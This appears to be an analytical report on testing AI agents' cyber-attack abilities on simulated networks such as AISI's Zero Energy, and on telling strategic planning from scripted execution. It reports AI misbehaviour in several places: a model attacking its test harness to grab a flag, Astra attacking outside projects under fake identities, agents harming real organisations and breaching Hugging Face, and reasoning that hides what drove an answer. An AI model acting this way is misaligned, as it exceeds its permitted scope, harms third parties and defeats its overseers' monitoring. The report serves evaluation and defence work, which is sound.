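OpenAI's experts told Astra which product to attack, and the attack ended once Astra had compromised it. An intruder in an organisation's network still has to find the right machine and the credentials for it. Testers study this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI has published results from ranges called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Before April 2026 no model had completed any of them. By December two OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, the hardest, in every run that AISI could finish.

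### How a range grades an agent

Suppose testers build a copy of a small hospital's network to find out whether an agent could reach the patient records. They have to decide where the agent starts. An agent that starts outside the network has to break in first. Testers can skip that stage by starting it on a receptionist's computer with her password, which is called an "assumed compromise" test, but a success then shows only what an intruder could do once inside. Results from the two starting points aren't comparable, even on the same network.

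The testers also need an objective they can check. Proof of access, such as a password that exists in only one place on the network, is easier to check because the agent either produces it or doesn't. An objective like "Do as much damage as you can" would leave the agent more to decide, but somebody would have to judge the result.

If the designers have planned a route, they can list its steps and count how many the agent completes. The count shows how far a failed run got, but it can mislead because steps differ in difficulty and an agent may find a shortcut that the designers missed.

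Every run needs a limit on tokens, time or money. AISI has found that raising the compute limit changes how capable agents appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A failed run therefore shows only that the agent couldn't finish within its limit.

The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the run. A run on a large range can take many hours, and AISI's main results come from ten or twelve runs per model. That many runs are enough to distinguish an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but not to rank two agents that both succeed sometimes.

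AISI used this approach in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on two purpose-built ranges. The American security company SpecterOps designed and built the ranges, according to an AISI testimonial on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising SpecterOps' ranges.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The Last Ones has 32 steps. If the steps are independent and an agent completes each with probability p, it completes all of them with probability p^32. An agent that gets 98 per cent of steps right would finish about 52 per cent of its runs, and one that gets 95 per cent right would finish about 19 per cent. The first agent is more than twice as likely to complete the whole attack, even though the difference of three percentage points is hard to notice in tests of single steps.

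This formula assumes that one mistake ends the run, which is rarely true on a range. An agent that runs a faulty command usually gets an error message and can try something else. Suppose an agent gets a step right 80 per cent of the time and can make three independent attempts at each step. With a single attempt per step, it would finish fewer than one run in a thousand, but with three it gets through each step 99.2 per cent of the time and finishes about 77 per cent of its runs. It would do better than an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time but never notices its mistakes.

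Extra attempts help less when the mistakes have a common cause. An agent that has misunderstood how two parts of the network connect may try the same wrong idea in five different forms. Extra attempts don't help at all with a step that is beyond the agent's ability, as with separate expert tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never reached the end. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, that average would imply a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and the model would have finished roughly one run in five. Because it finished none, some of the later steps may have been much harder for it than the earlier ones. The evidence is weak, since a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing would still fail ten runs in a row about 9 to 11 per cent of the time.

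### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended company network". AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it, or an average of 38 minutes per step. Nobody defends the network during the test, and its machines have no software to detect an intruder.

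Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's April report and 6 of 10 in a later one. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report on that model and 3 of 10 in the next.

With so few runs, chance could have affected these figures a lot. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of 26 to 88 per cent. Mythos Preview may therefore not have improved between the reports, although testers used more than one version of it. GPT-5.5's score rose by only one run, which is too little to show that it improved.

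The Last Ones requires an agent to link separate hacking tasks, so a successful run is an operation rather than a set of exercises. Its designers still chose the target and the objective, and they built a chain of weaknesses connecting the two.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a physical process such as cooling a plant. Mythos Preview was again the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. The range tests whether an agent can carry an operation beyond ordinary office computers into a less familiar kind of system, which is useful because an agent that handles corporate networks well might fail on other systems. However, the agent still does not choose its own targets, and Cooling Tower also has a planted route.

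### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, helped review the design.

The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the details from AISI's technical report. The company has three Active Directory forests, for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest is a self-contained set of them, so an intruder who controls the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research one.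 Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity.

Each agent started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove this, it had to submit the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled form of it that an intruder can reuse as a credential. AISI told the agent the goal but gave it no hints about how to reach it.

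| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit on AISI's separate hacking tasks, so it would probably have failed under that limit. The times are the agents' running times and aren't comparable with the 20 hours a person would need for The Last Ones.

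OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Between the two releases, the median cost of a success fell by about 60 per cent. Both costs are small compared with the price of a professional penetration test, so the drop in time taken may matter more than the drop in cost, especially on a network where someone is looking for intruders.

Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to its objective, and the NCSC's review of the design had found no complete route either, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. When an agent fails on The Last Ones, its testers know that a better agent could have finished. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it could not have known whether the agent was too weak or the task was impossible. The Astra models' successes show that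 the task was possible, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about its ability.

Partial progress is harder to grade without a planned route, because there is no agreed list of steps to count. A grader can see from the records that a failed agent broke into three machines, but may not be able to tell whether this brought the agent closer to its goal.

AISI reports that the Astra models behaved in a way it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the details of operating systems and network protocols. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold.

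Some of the novelty may come from the range rather than the models. On The Last Ones, an agent that looked carefully could find a planted weakness, so it had less need to invent a technique. AISI also ran Zero Energy without internet access, so an agent could not download tools it lacked. The work is still impressive, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions. But an older model might have shown a little of the same behaviour if its tests had required it.

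On The Last Ones, an agent has to find and join steps that the designers prepared. On Zero Energy, it also has to work out what the steps could be, which is much closer to what a real intruder does. But a model that realises it is being tested may expect the problem to have a solution and keep going for 40 hours, whereas a real intruder with no sign of progress has to consider giving up and trying a different company.

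### Twelve runs and one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are fairly strong evidence that it can complete Zero Energy consistently. They give a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of 78 per cent on its success rate there. If the true rate were 78 per cent, the model would succeed 12 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, and less often at lower rates. The bound for GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is 76 per cent, or 66 per cent if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

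The claim doesn't extend to other networks, because every run used the same one. Repeated runs show how much the agent's results on that network vary by chance, but not how much they would change on a different network.

AISI's test provides one observation for estimating what share of well-defended company networks the model could take over. If AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all such networks, one success in one attempt would give a lower bound of only 5 per cent on that share. Raising the bound to 78 per cent would require 12 successes on 12 networks. At five months per network, a single team would need five years to build them, and the first ones would be badly out of date by the end.

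A defender who knows something about real networks can still make a reasonable guess. Based on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British organisations' networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. He also warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. This is consistent with his estimate, which concerns the weaker networks in a large population.

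### What made the test easier or harder

The most awkward flaw in Zero Energy was a misconfigured router that let the agents reach the internal servers directly. AISI had meant them to start outside the protected part of the network and take over some outward-facing machines first. They still had no passwords, but they skipped much of the work of getting in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of the agents' starting position as one of assumed compromise.

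The results are therefore evidence about what the Astra models can do from inside a hardened network, but provide little evidence about whether they could get into one. AISI plans to isolate the next version more strictly and to test agents from both outside and inside the network. If an agent does much worse from outside, the difference will show how much the mistake helped.

The mistake also weakens the argument from the NCSC's review. AISI missed the router problem in its own checks, so careful people can overlook something important in this network. A route that reviewers didn't find may have been very hard to find, or they may have missed it.

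Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off because they didn't work well on simulated machines. This matters more than in most tests because the objective was itself a stored credential. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards, though AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither condition is unusual in real companies, many of which patch late, but both made the network slightly less secure than "hardened" suggests.

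Zero Energy's small network could have helped or hindered the agents. It has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. A larger network would have given an agent more to search and more chances to get lost, but also more weak points, including employees who could be tricked. A company that keeps its accounts with a cloud provider presents a different problem, and AISI notes that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today.

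Other conditions held the agents back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. That seems right for this network and starting point, but the results may not be a minimum for real attacks, since a real network may have the protections that Zero Energy lacked.

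The lack of internet access was partly a safety measure. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls and live monitoring that followed. As agents become more capable, testers may have to give up more realism to keep a range safe.

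AISI also switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's public models, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat the test. The protection from these safeguards may be temporary, because Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, and people who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

### Defenders who respond

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and act on them. Automated protection behaves much the same way each time, so an agent it blocks can study what happened and try again. A security team can disconnect the machine, change the passwords the agent has collected and look for the agent elsewhere.

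This kind of response removes much of the benefit of recovering from mistakes. A failed attempt on an undefended range takes a few minutes, but on a watched network it may also produce an alert, and the third or fourth alert may end the operation. The agent allowed three attempts at each of 32 steps would make about eight failed attempts in a typical run. If each one carried a 10 per cent chance of getting the agent shut out, its chance of finishing would fall from 77 per cent to roughly 33 per cent.

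An agent can also become more dangerous to a defended network by getting faster, even if it gets no better at hiding. Suppose a security team shuts out intruders after 24 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have a 17 per cent chance of finishing in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would have a 53 per cent chance, and its fastest run about 80 per cent. If the team took only four hours on average, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have a 2 per cent chance. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because no one has published how visible the Astra models' attacks were or how a team would have responded.

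Haigh says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Diario TI reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, though this helps only if the defenders react in time. The results are not evidence that the models can't avoid detection, either. AISI asked the agents for a password hash but didn't ask them to stay undetected, and alerts had no consequences, so the agents had no reason to avoid setting them off.

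Testers can measure stealth separately, as Irregular does with short evasion tasks, on which Astra barely improved on its predecessor. But an agent that does nothing is very hard to detect. The main difficulty is staying hidden while getting something done, and a short evasion test leaves that out.

Testers could measure both together on a range. They would record each alert, when it happened and how far the agent had got by then. From this they could calculate how often the agent would have finished before a team with a given response time caught it. This method is cheap because it needs no defenders during the test. The result is approximate, because an agent that knew it might get caught would probably act differently, and a team that found one compromised machine would change the rest of the network.

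The better experiment would put real defenders on the range and compare the same agent's results with and without them. Staffing it would be expensive, because twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would need about 185 hours of continuous monitoring. The defenders would also have to start each run without knowing how the agent got in before. Even then, they would know that an attack was coming, while a real security team spends most of its time on false alarms and might do worse.

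Tests with live opponents are possible if the opponents are machines, as in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Machine defenders don't get tired and testers can reset them between runs, so they would solve both the cost and the memory problem. An agent's success would then depend on the quality of the defending software, and a poor defender could make an ordinary attacker look excellent.

### From one network to several

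Even with a good security team, Zero Energy would still test only one operation, because there is one company and one thing to take from it. An agent can use its entire budget there without having to consider whether another target would be better.

A range for testing campaigns would need several organisations, with information in one that affects what an agent should do in another. It could be modelled on the intelligence service's fishing campaign, with a law firm, a ministry, a trade association and a research institute, each with its own small network. The agent would have a broad aim that it could pursue through any of them. Some of the networks should hold nothing of value. The agent would then have to decide where to begin, how long to persist and what to leave alone to avoid alerting the other organisations.

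Grading such a test would be much harder than checking a password hash. Two agents might both learn the neighbour's lowest quota, one from a single letter and the other after breaking into everything and setting off alarms in all four places. The testers would have to decide in advance how heavily to penalise an alarm, and an agent's rank could depend on the penalty they chose.

The test would also have to run for a long time. Testers could speed it up, for instance by making a month of routine changes to the networks in a day, but the agent would then have less time to react than a real attacker. In real time, testing a three-month campaign would take longer than the ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

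## How to tell strategic reasoning from scripted execution

An agent that submits the right password hash has reached its goal, but the hash doesn't show how the agent found the route. It may have reasoned its way through the network, remembered a similar one, or followed a plan it was given. The difference matters for predicting what the agent will do next, because a remembered or supplied plan may fail when the network changes.

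### Four grades of decision

One way to sort agents is by how much they decide for themselves. The table gives four grades, with examples from the intelligence service's search for the fishing quota.

| Grade | The agent receives | The agent settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed script | Nothing | It runs twelve commands that its operator wrote for the law firm's network |
| 2 | A plan | The next action within the plan | Told to get a lawyer's password and then open the case files, it decides how to get the password |
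| 3 | An objective | The plan | Told to copy the law firm's advice, it works out a route to the files |
| 4 | A broad aim | Objectives, targets, timing and resources | Told to learn the quota, it decides whether to try the law firm or the ministry, when, and how hard |

An agent's grade is separate from its autonomy and its technical skill. For example, a computer worm needs no supervision, but it only follows its author's script.

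An agent's choice counts toward a grade only if it depends on the evidence, meaning the agent would have chosen differently if the relevant facts had been different. A program that picks targets at random makes its own choice but does no reasoning, so that choice doesn't count. Testers can check this by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the choice changes.

The military makes similar distinctions under different names. *Joint Operations*, a US armed forces doctrine manual, describes three levels of warfare. Units fight battles and engagements at the tactical level. Commanders plan and run campaigns at the operational level. At the strategic level, a nation sets its objectives and commits its resources to them. In the fishing example, the government's decision to find out the quota is strategic, the choice between the law firm and the ministry is operational, and the route through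 the law firm's network is tactical.

The fourth grade is therefore closest to what a military officer would call operational planning, because the agent chooses among objectives that serve an aim someone else has set. Most of what people call "strategic" in a cyber agent is more modest than strategy in the military sense.

### From one success to a general ability

Suppose an agent takes over a test network, and someone concludes that it can plan operations in general. The argument needs five premises:

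1. The agent reached the goal.
2. The task, the prompt and the scaffold did not supply the route.
3. The agent did not recall the route from its training data.
4. The agent changed its plan when the evidence required it.
5. The agent does the same on networks of different design.

An agent can get a perfect score without achieving the goal, because the flag is only a proxy for the goal and the agent may get it some other way. OpenAI tested for this by hiding a second flag in the software surrounding some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a collection of exploit-writing tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that software in 55.4 per cent of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3 per cent of the time. A scorer who looked only for a flag could have credited GPT-5.6 Sol with exploits it never wrote. ExploitGym's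 own scoring guards against shortcuts by having a second model confirm that the agent used the intended flaw.

Designers can also reveal more of the answer than they intend. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim models inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A cyber range has many more names and settings that could reveal an attack route. Testers can search for such leaks and run the same task with and without each deliberate hint. If the scaffold has a component that writes plans, they can remove it and see how much the agent's results fall.

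When a test uses public material, a model may succeed by recalling it. The usual remedy is to use new targets, such as OpenAI's set of browser-engine flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a fall from 100 to 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which is probably OpenAI's set. Recall may not explain the whole fall. The newer flaws may be harder, and the 100 per cent score includes credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success.

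An agent can rely on remembered techniques and still reason strategically, as human experts do, but it must not have memorized the combination of techniques that the test network requires. Using a newly built network with no published walkthrough is enough to rule that out, even if every step is familiar.

Evidence that agents revise their plans is easier to find than it was a year ago. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), AI models achieved all eight attack objectives that Booz Allen set them in a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant. The models knew the boundaries of the network but had no engineering documents. In one run, a model tried to alter what the plant's operators saw but edited the wrong version of the display. It noticed that the screens had not changed, looked for the version in use and rebuilt its attack. This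 is a real correction because the model recognized the failure and found its cause.

An agent with a long list of things to try can look as if it is replanning when it is only moving down the list. Testers could tell the difference by changing the network during the run. Suppose an agent plans to use one administrator's account at steps 12, 15 and 18, and the testers delete the account after step 12. An agent working down a list will fail at step 15, try another account, and then fail again at step 18, while an agent that understands its own plan will recognize at step 15 that step 18 must change too.

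Testing the last premise requires other networks and other objectives. Changing the objective takes much less work, because the testers can reuse a network they already have. For example, they might ask the agent for a document in a folder open to every employee. An agent that goes straight to the folder has worked out its plan from the objective, whereas one that first takes over the whole network, as it always does, is following a routine that works.

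### Experiments that take the planner away

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, compared agents that followed an expert's plan with agents that made their own. They built a company network of several Windows machines, gave each agent a foothold and asked it to reach a protected file. The second of two scenarios needed more moves between machines than the first.

Each model worked under three arrangements. With an expert's plan, it received a fixed, ordered list of tasks, with a check for each. With its own plan, it wrote the list and the checks itself. With full autonomy, it had only the goal and what it could see from its foothold, and it began by mapping the machines, accounts and possible routes between them. With the expert's plan, the agent works only at the second of the four grades. The other two arrangements test the third grade, and none tests the fourth,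 because the objective is always the file.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed out of the number on its list.

| Model | Scenario 1: expert's plan | Own plan | Full autonomy | Scenario 2: expert's plan | Own plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
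| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

These fractions are unreliable because an agent that writes its own task list can raise its score by splitting an easy job into five tasks, and because each figure is the best of several runs. Whether the agent got the file is a safer measure. In the first scenario, three of the five models got it with the expert's plan. Sonnet with full autonomy completed 16 of its 20 tasks but never reached the file, and it used 1.25 million tokens, compared with 129,000 when it had the expert's plan.

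In the first scenario, Sonnet could evidently carry out every step of a route that worked, so it needed help with the plan. In the second, no model finished even when an expert had planned everything. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is often carrying out and checking the steps rather than forming an abstract plan, which fits the second scenario better than the first. The expert's plan also came with checks, so some of its benefit may have come from confirming when a step had worked.

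In two runs of the first scenario, the agents made their own plans, but only one revised its plan after a failure. Opus couldn't find the administrator's credentials its plan required, so it reached the file by another path. Sonnet also failed to get the credentials it needed, but it carried on as if it had them, tried an old password on a machine where it didn't work, and never reached the file. An assessor would learn much more about planning by reading what each agent did after its failure than by counting completed tasks.

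The model had some help even under "full autonomy." The scaffold included an instruction to map the network and mark possible routes, which is a good first step in planning. A stricter test would leave out that instruction.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change in *On the feasibility of using LLMs to execute multistage network attacks*. According to Mamun and colleagues, the software translates a model's high-level intentions into working commands, so the model decides what to do and specialised sub-agents operate the tools. If a model succeeds with such software and fails without it, poor planning did not cause the failure. Mamun and colleagues object that the software hides the faulty commands that often stop an attack. That objection is fair if the software is used to measure the threat, but an experiment on planning should hide those errors.

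A fuller experiment would have one model plan and another carry out the plan, and would test every combination of models. If results depended mainly on which model did the planning, the testers would know that the difficulty lay in planning. Mamun and colleagues used the same model throughout each run, so their results can't show whether planning or execution was harder.

Testing plans that nobody carries out is a poor substitute for testing execution, because a written plan can rely on access the attacker doesn't have. The security firm Frenos ran 16,980 tests of ten models, according to Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Of these, 13,884 concerned single decisions and 2,520 complete plans for attacks on water and power systems. Three leading commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable about 90 per cent of the time. But models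 sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, which is the mistake that made Sonnet fail. As a security vendor, Frenos has an interest in alarming results, though it says that the study did not show models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

### A machine that looks everything up

All these tests judge an agent by what it does. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length, written by its programmers. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It could pass for a person, but the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers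 who wrote the list.

In principle, the makers of a cyber agent could store a good next command for every possible history of commands and responses. On a cyber range, nobody could tell this agent from one that reasons.

Nobody could build Block's table. If an attack takes 100 commands and the network can respond to each in ten ways, the table needs about 10^99 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that does well in many situations its makers never saw must be working out at least some of its answers. Block's argument is a good reason not to define planning as success on tests, but success is still decent evidence of planning when the tests are varied enough.

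The features that vary between test networks have to interact, so that the right response to one depends on several others. Suppose a cyber range has 20 features, such as whether a certain server is running, and each can be on or off. That gives just over a million different networks, far too many to store a route for each. But if the agent can deal with each feature separately, a modest script with 40 simple rules would cover every network and pass. Testing on a hundred networks that differ only in names and addresses would be little better than testing on one.

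### Reading the agent's reasoning

If an agent's behaviour leaves some doubt, assessors can examine the reasoning behind it. Current models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and a scaffold can log that text with every command and response. AISI relied on such evidence when it reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses and designed experiments on Zero Energy. Assessors can also use these logs to identify good planning even when a run failed, and to check whether a successful run depended on a lucky guess.

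An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra writes less of it and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. In some tests, OpenAI changed the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the written reasoning revealed the effect. On one set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A cyber agent could similarly follow a clue the test designers left in a file and write that it had deduced the route.

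In another of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else. It answered correctly, but its written reasoning was about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and didn't show how it reached the answer.

This is less damaging for a long attack than for a quiz question. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and an agent that works for 15 hours probably has to write down much of what it has learned. OpenAI also finds that monitors that see a model's actions detect sabotage much better than monitors that see only its reasoning. Assessors should therefore give most weight to the commands an agent runs. If an agent writes that it suspects a server trusts a certain machine, runs a check that could have proved it wrong, and acts on the result, the reasoning and the behaviour support each other.

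Testers could also replay the run from that moment with a different result for the check. If the agent carries on the same way, it was not using the check, even if its notes looked scientific. OpenAI uses a similar method for another purpose: it takes saved coding tasks, keeps the conversation fixed up to a certain point and has different models continue from there. Replaying a cyber range is harder because testers also have to restore every machine to its earlier state, but simulated machines make this possible.

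### Where Zero Energy falls

AISI built Zero Energy to test the third grade. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path". The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the first premise of the argument holds.

The second also holds up well, because the agents had no hints. According to Help Net Security, the misconfigured router let an agent disguise its connections as internal ones, but the agent had to discover that itself. The designers didn't know about this shortcut, so finding it is good evidence of planning.

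The agents can't have remembered a route through a new, unpublished network, though they surely remembered many techniques. According to Mathur, AISI also saw them adapt to unfamiliar problems. The evidence that they can change their plans is a little weaker, because the network stayed the same and no defender spoiled a plan that had been working. AISI also describes the agents' hypotheses and experiments, but there are no published replays to confirm that the results guided the agents.

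The last premise is the weakest because every run used the same network and objective. Astra's results on Irregular's ten scenarios, which test planning and recovery from failures, make it less likely that Zero Energy happened to suit Astra. Overall, the evidence is strong that both Astra models can plan an operation on that network and fairly good that they can do so on others. They belong at the third grade, though there is some doubt about how widely that grade applies.

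Zero Energy can't place them at the fourth. To see why, compare two agents with the same technical skill, one that is excellent at choosing targets and one that chooses at random. Observing a success multiplies the odds that an agent is the good chooser by

P(success | good chooser) / P(success | random chooser).

On a range with one target and one assigned objective, a strategic agent and a scripted one attack the same thing and succeed equally often. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of successes changes the odds that an agent is strategic. Skill at planning an operation may well go together with skill at choosing one, but Zero Energy provides no evidence of that link.

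The closest thing to evidence for the fourth grade is a misbehaviour test described in OpenAI's system card for Astra. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where previous attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge. It created fake identities and made useful contributions first, so that developers would trust it enough to accept malicious code. This behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they were edited to rule it out more explicitly.

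Astra chose those targets itself and delayed the attack until it had earned some trust, which are two of the choices that define the fourth grade. However, AISI had assigned the goal. Other models simulated every response, so the plan was never tested on a real developer, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. The result is worrying for anyone who has to control such a model, but it is weak evidence that the model could choose well among real targets.

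### A test of the choice itself

Testing only the choice of target is much easier than testing a full campaign. The testers could use the same four organisations as in the fishing campaign but give them all weak security, so that almost any competent agent could get into whichever one it picked. They would tell the agent to find out the quota and give it background material and enough budget for one intrusion.

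They would then prepare twelve versions in which the background material points to each organisation three times. An agent that always attacked the ministry would be right three times, and one that chose at random would be right nine or more times in only about one of every 2,500 sets of twelve. Nine correct choices would therefore be strong evidence that the agent had used the material.

If a single obvious clue gave away the answer, this test would only measure reading comprehension. Harder versions should include conflicting clues and let the agent use part of its budget to find out more before it commits. In other versions, none of the four organisations should have the figure, so the right decision would be to stop. The testers should also change irrelevant details, such as the organisations' names, to check that the agent's choice stays the same.

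Testers can write similar pairs of tests for timing and resources. With one day left before the talks, the agent should take whatever it can get, but with eight months left it may do better to stay quiet. The testers could also let the agent start on the law firm and then have the firm lock every account, to see whether the agent revises its choices when opponents respond. Some of these cases have no single right answer, so the testers should begin with ones where experienced planners agree.

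### The view that the line doesn't matter

The grades draw lines across a continuum. An agent told to "copy the advice from the law firm" has less to decide than one told to "copy it from the law firm or the ministry", and that agent has less to decide than one told to "copy it from whoever has it". Strategy doesn't begin at any particular point in that series, which is a good reason to publish a list of the decisions an agent made along with its grade. The two ends of the series still differ, though, and most published tests are so close to one end that the exact position of the line hardly affects their grades.

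A more serious objection is that only outcomes matter to defenders, since the ministry loses its secret either way. In Booz Allen's tests, the models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own protocols, as a skilled engineer might, according to Help Net Security. Yet one of them took only about 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting within the plant's control systems. Knowing whether the attacker had reasoned or followed a script would not help the plant's security team during those 16 minutes. A person can also supply the strategy, so an expert directing a third-grade agent may be as dangerous as a fourth-grade agent working alone.

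The objection is largely correct for deciding how to protect a particular plant this year. It fails for estimating how many attacks to expect, because that number depends on whether people or agents have to make the decisions. If an intelligence service has ten people who can plan a campaign, and each can direct three at a time, it can run at most 30 campaigns at once, no matter how many third-grade agents it has. If its agents could choose their own targets well, the limit would be its computing budget.

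## What real incidents show about who planned them

A service with ten planners is limited to 30 campaigns only if people still have to do the planning. Real attacks are hard to use as evidence of whether they do, because investigators see an attacker's actions, but the attacker's grade depends on who made the decisions behind them.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew then that the intruders were AI agents OpenAI was testing. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

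### Which records show a decision

Suppose the log of a break-in at a fisheries ministry shows that the intruder searched the mail server before the file server. The log would look the same whether a person chose that order, a script set it, or an agent worked it out, so investigators need other records to tell which happened.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's logs | What the intruder did, and when | The victim |
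| Prompts | What a person asked for and left open | The operator, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| The agent's transcript | What it tried, and the reasons it wrote down | The same |
| The scaffold's code | Which steps its makers fixed in advance | The operator |
| Messages between agents | Which agent gave work to which | Whoever runs the system that carries them |
| The operators' own discussions | Who chose the aim and the targets | The operators |

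Outsiders rarely have all the records that would show who planned an attack. A developer can read what attackers typed to its model, but not what they said to each other when choosing their victims. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators may have only the victim's logs.

The best-documented cases of agents making their own plans are accidents during tests, because one organisation has usually set the task, run the agents and kept the transcripts. It is harder to tell who planned a deliberate attack.

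### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

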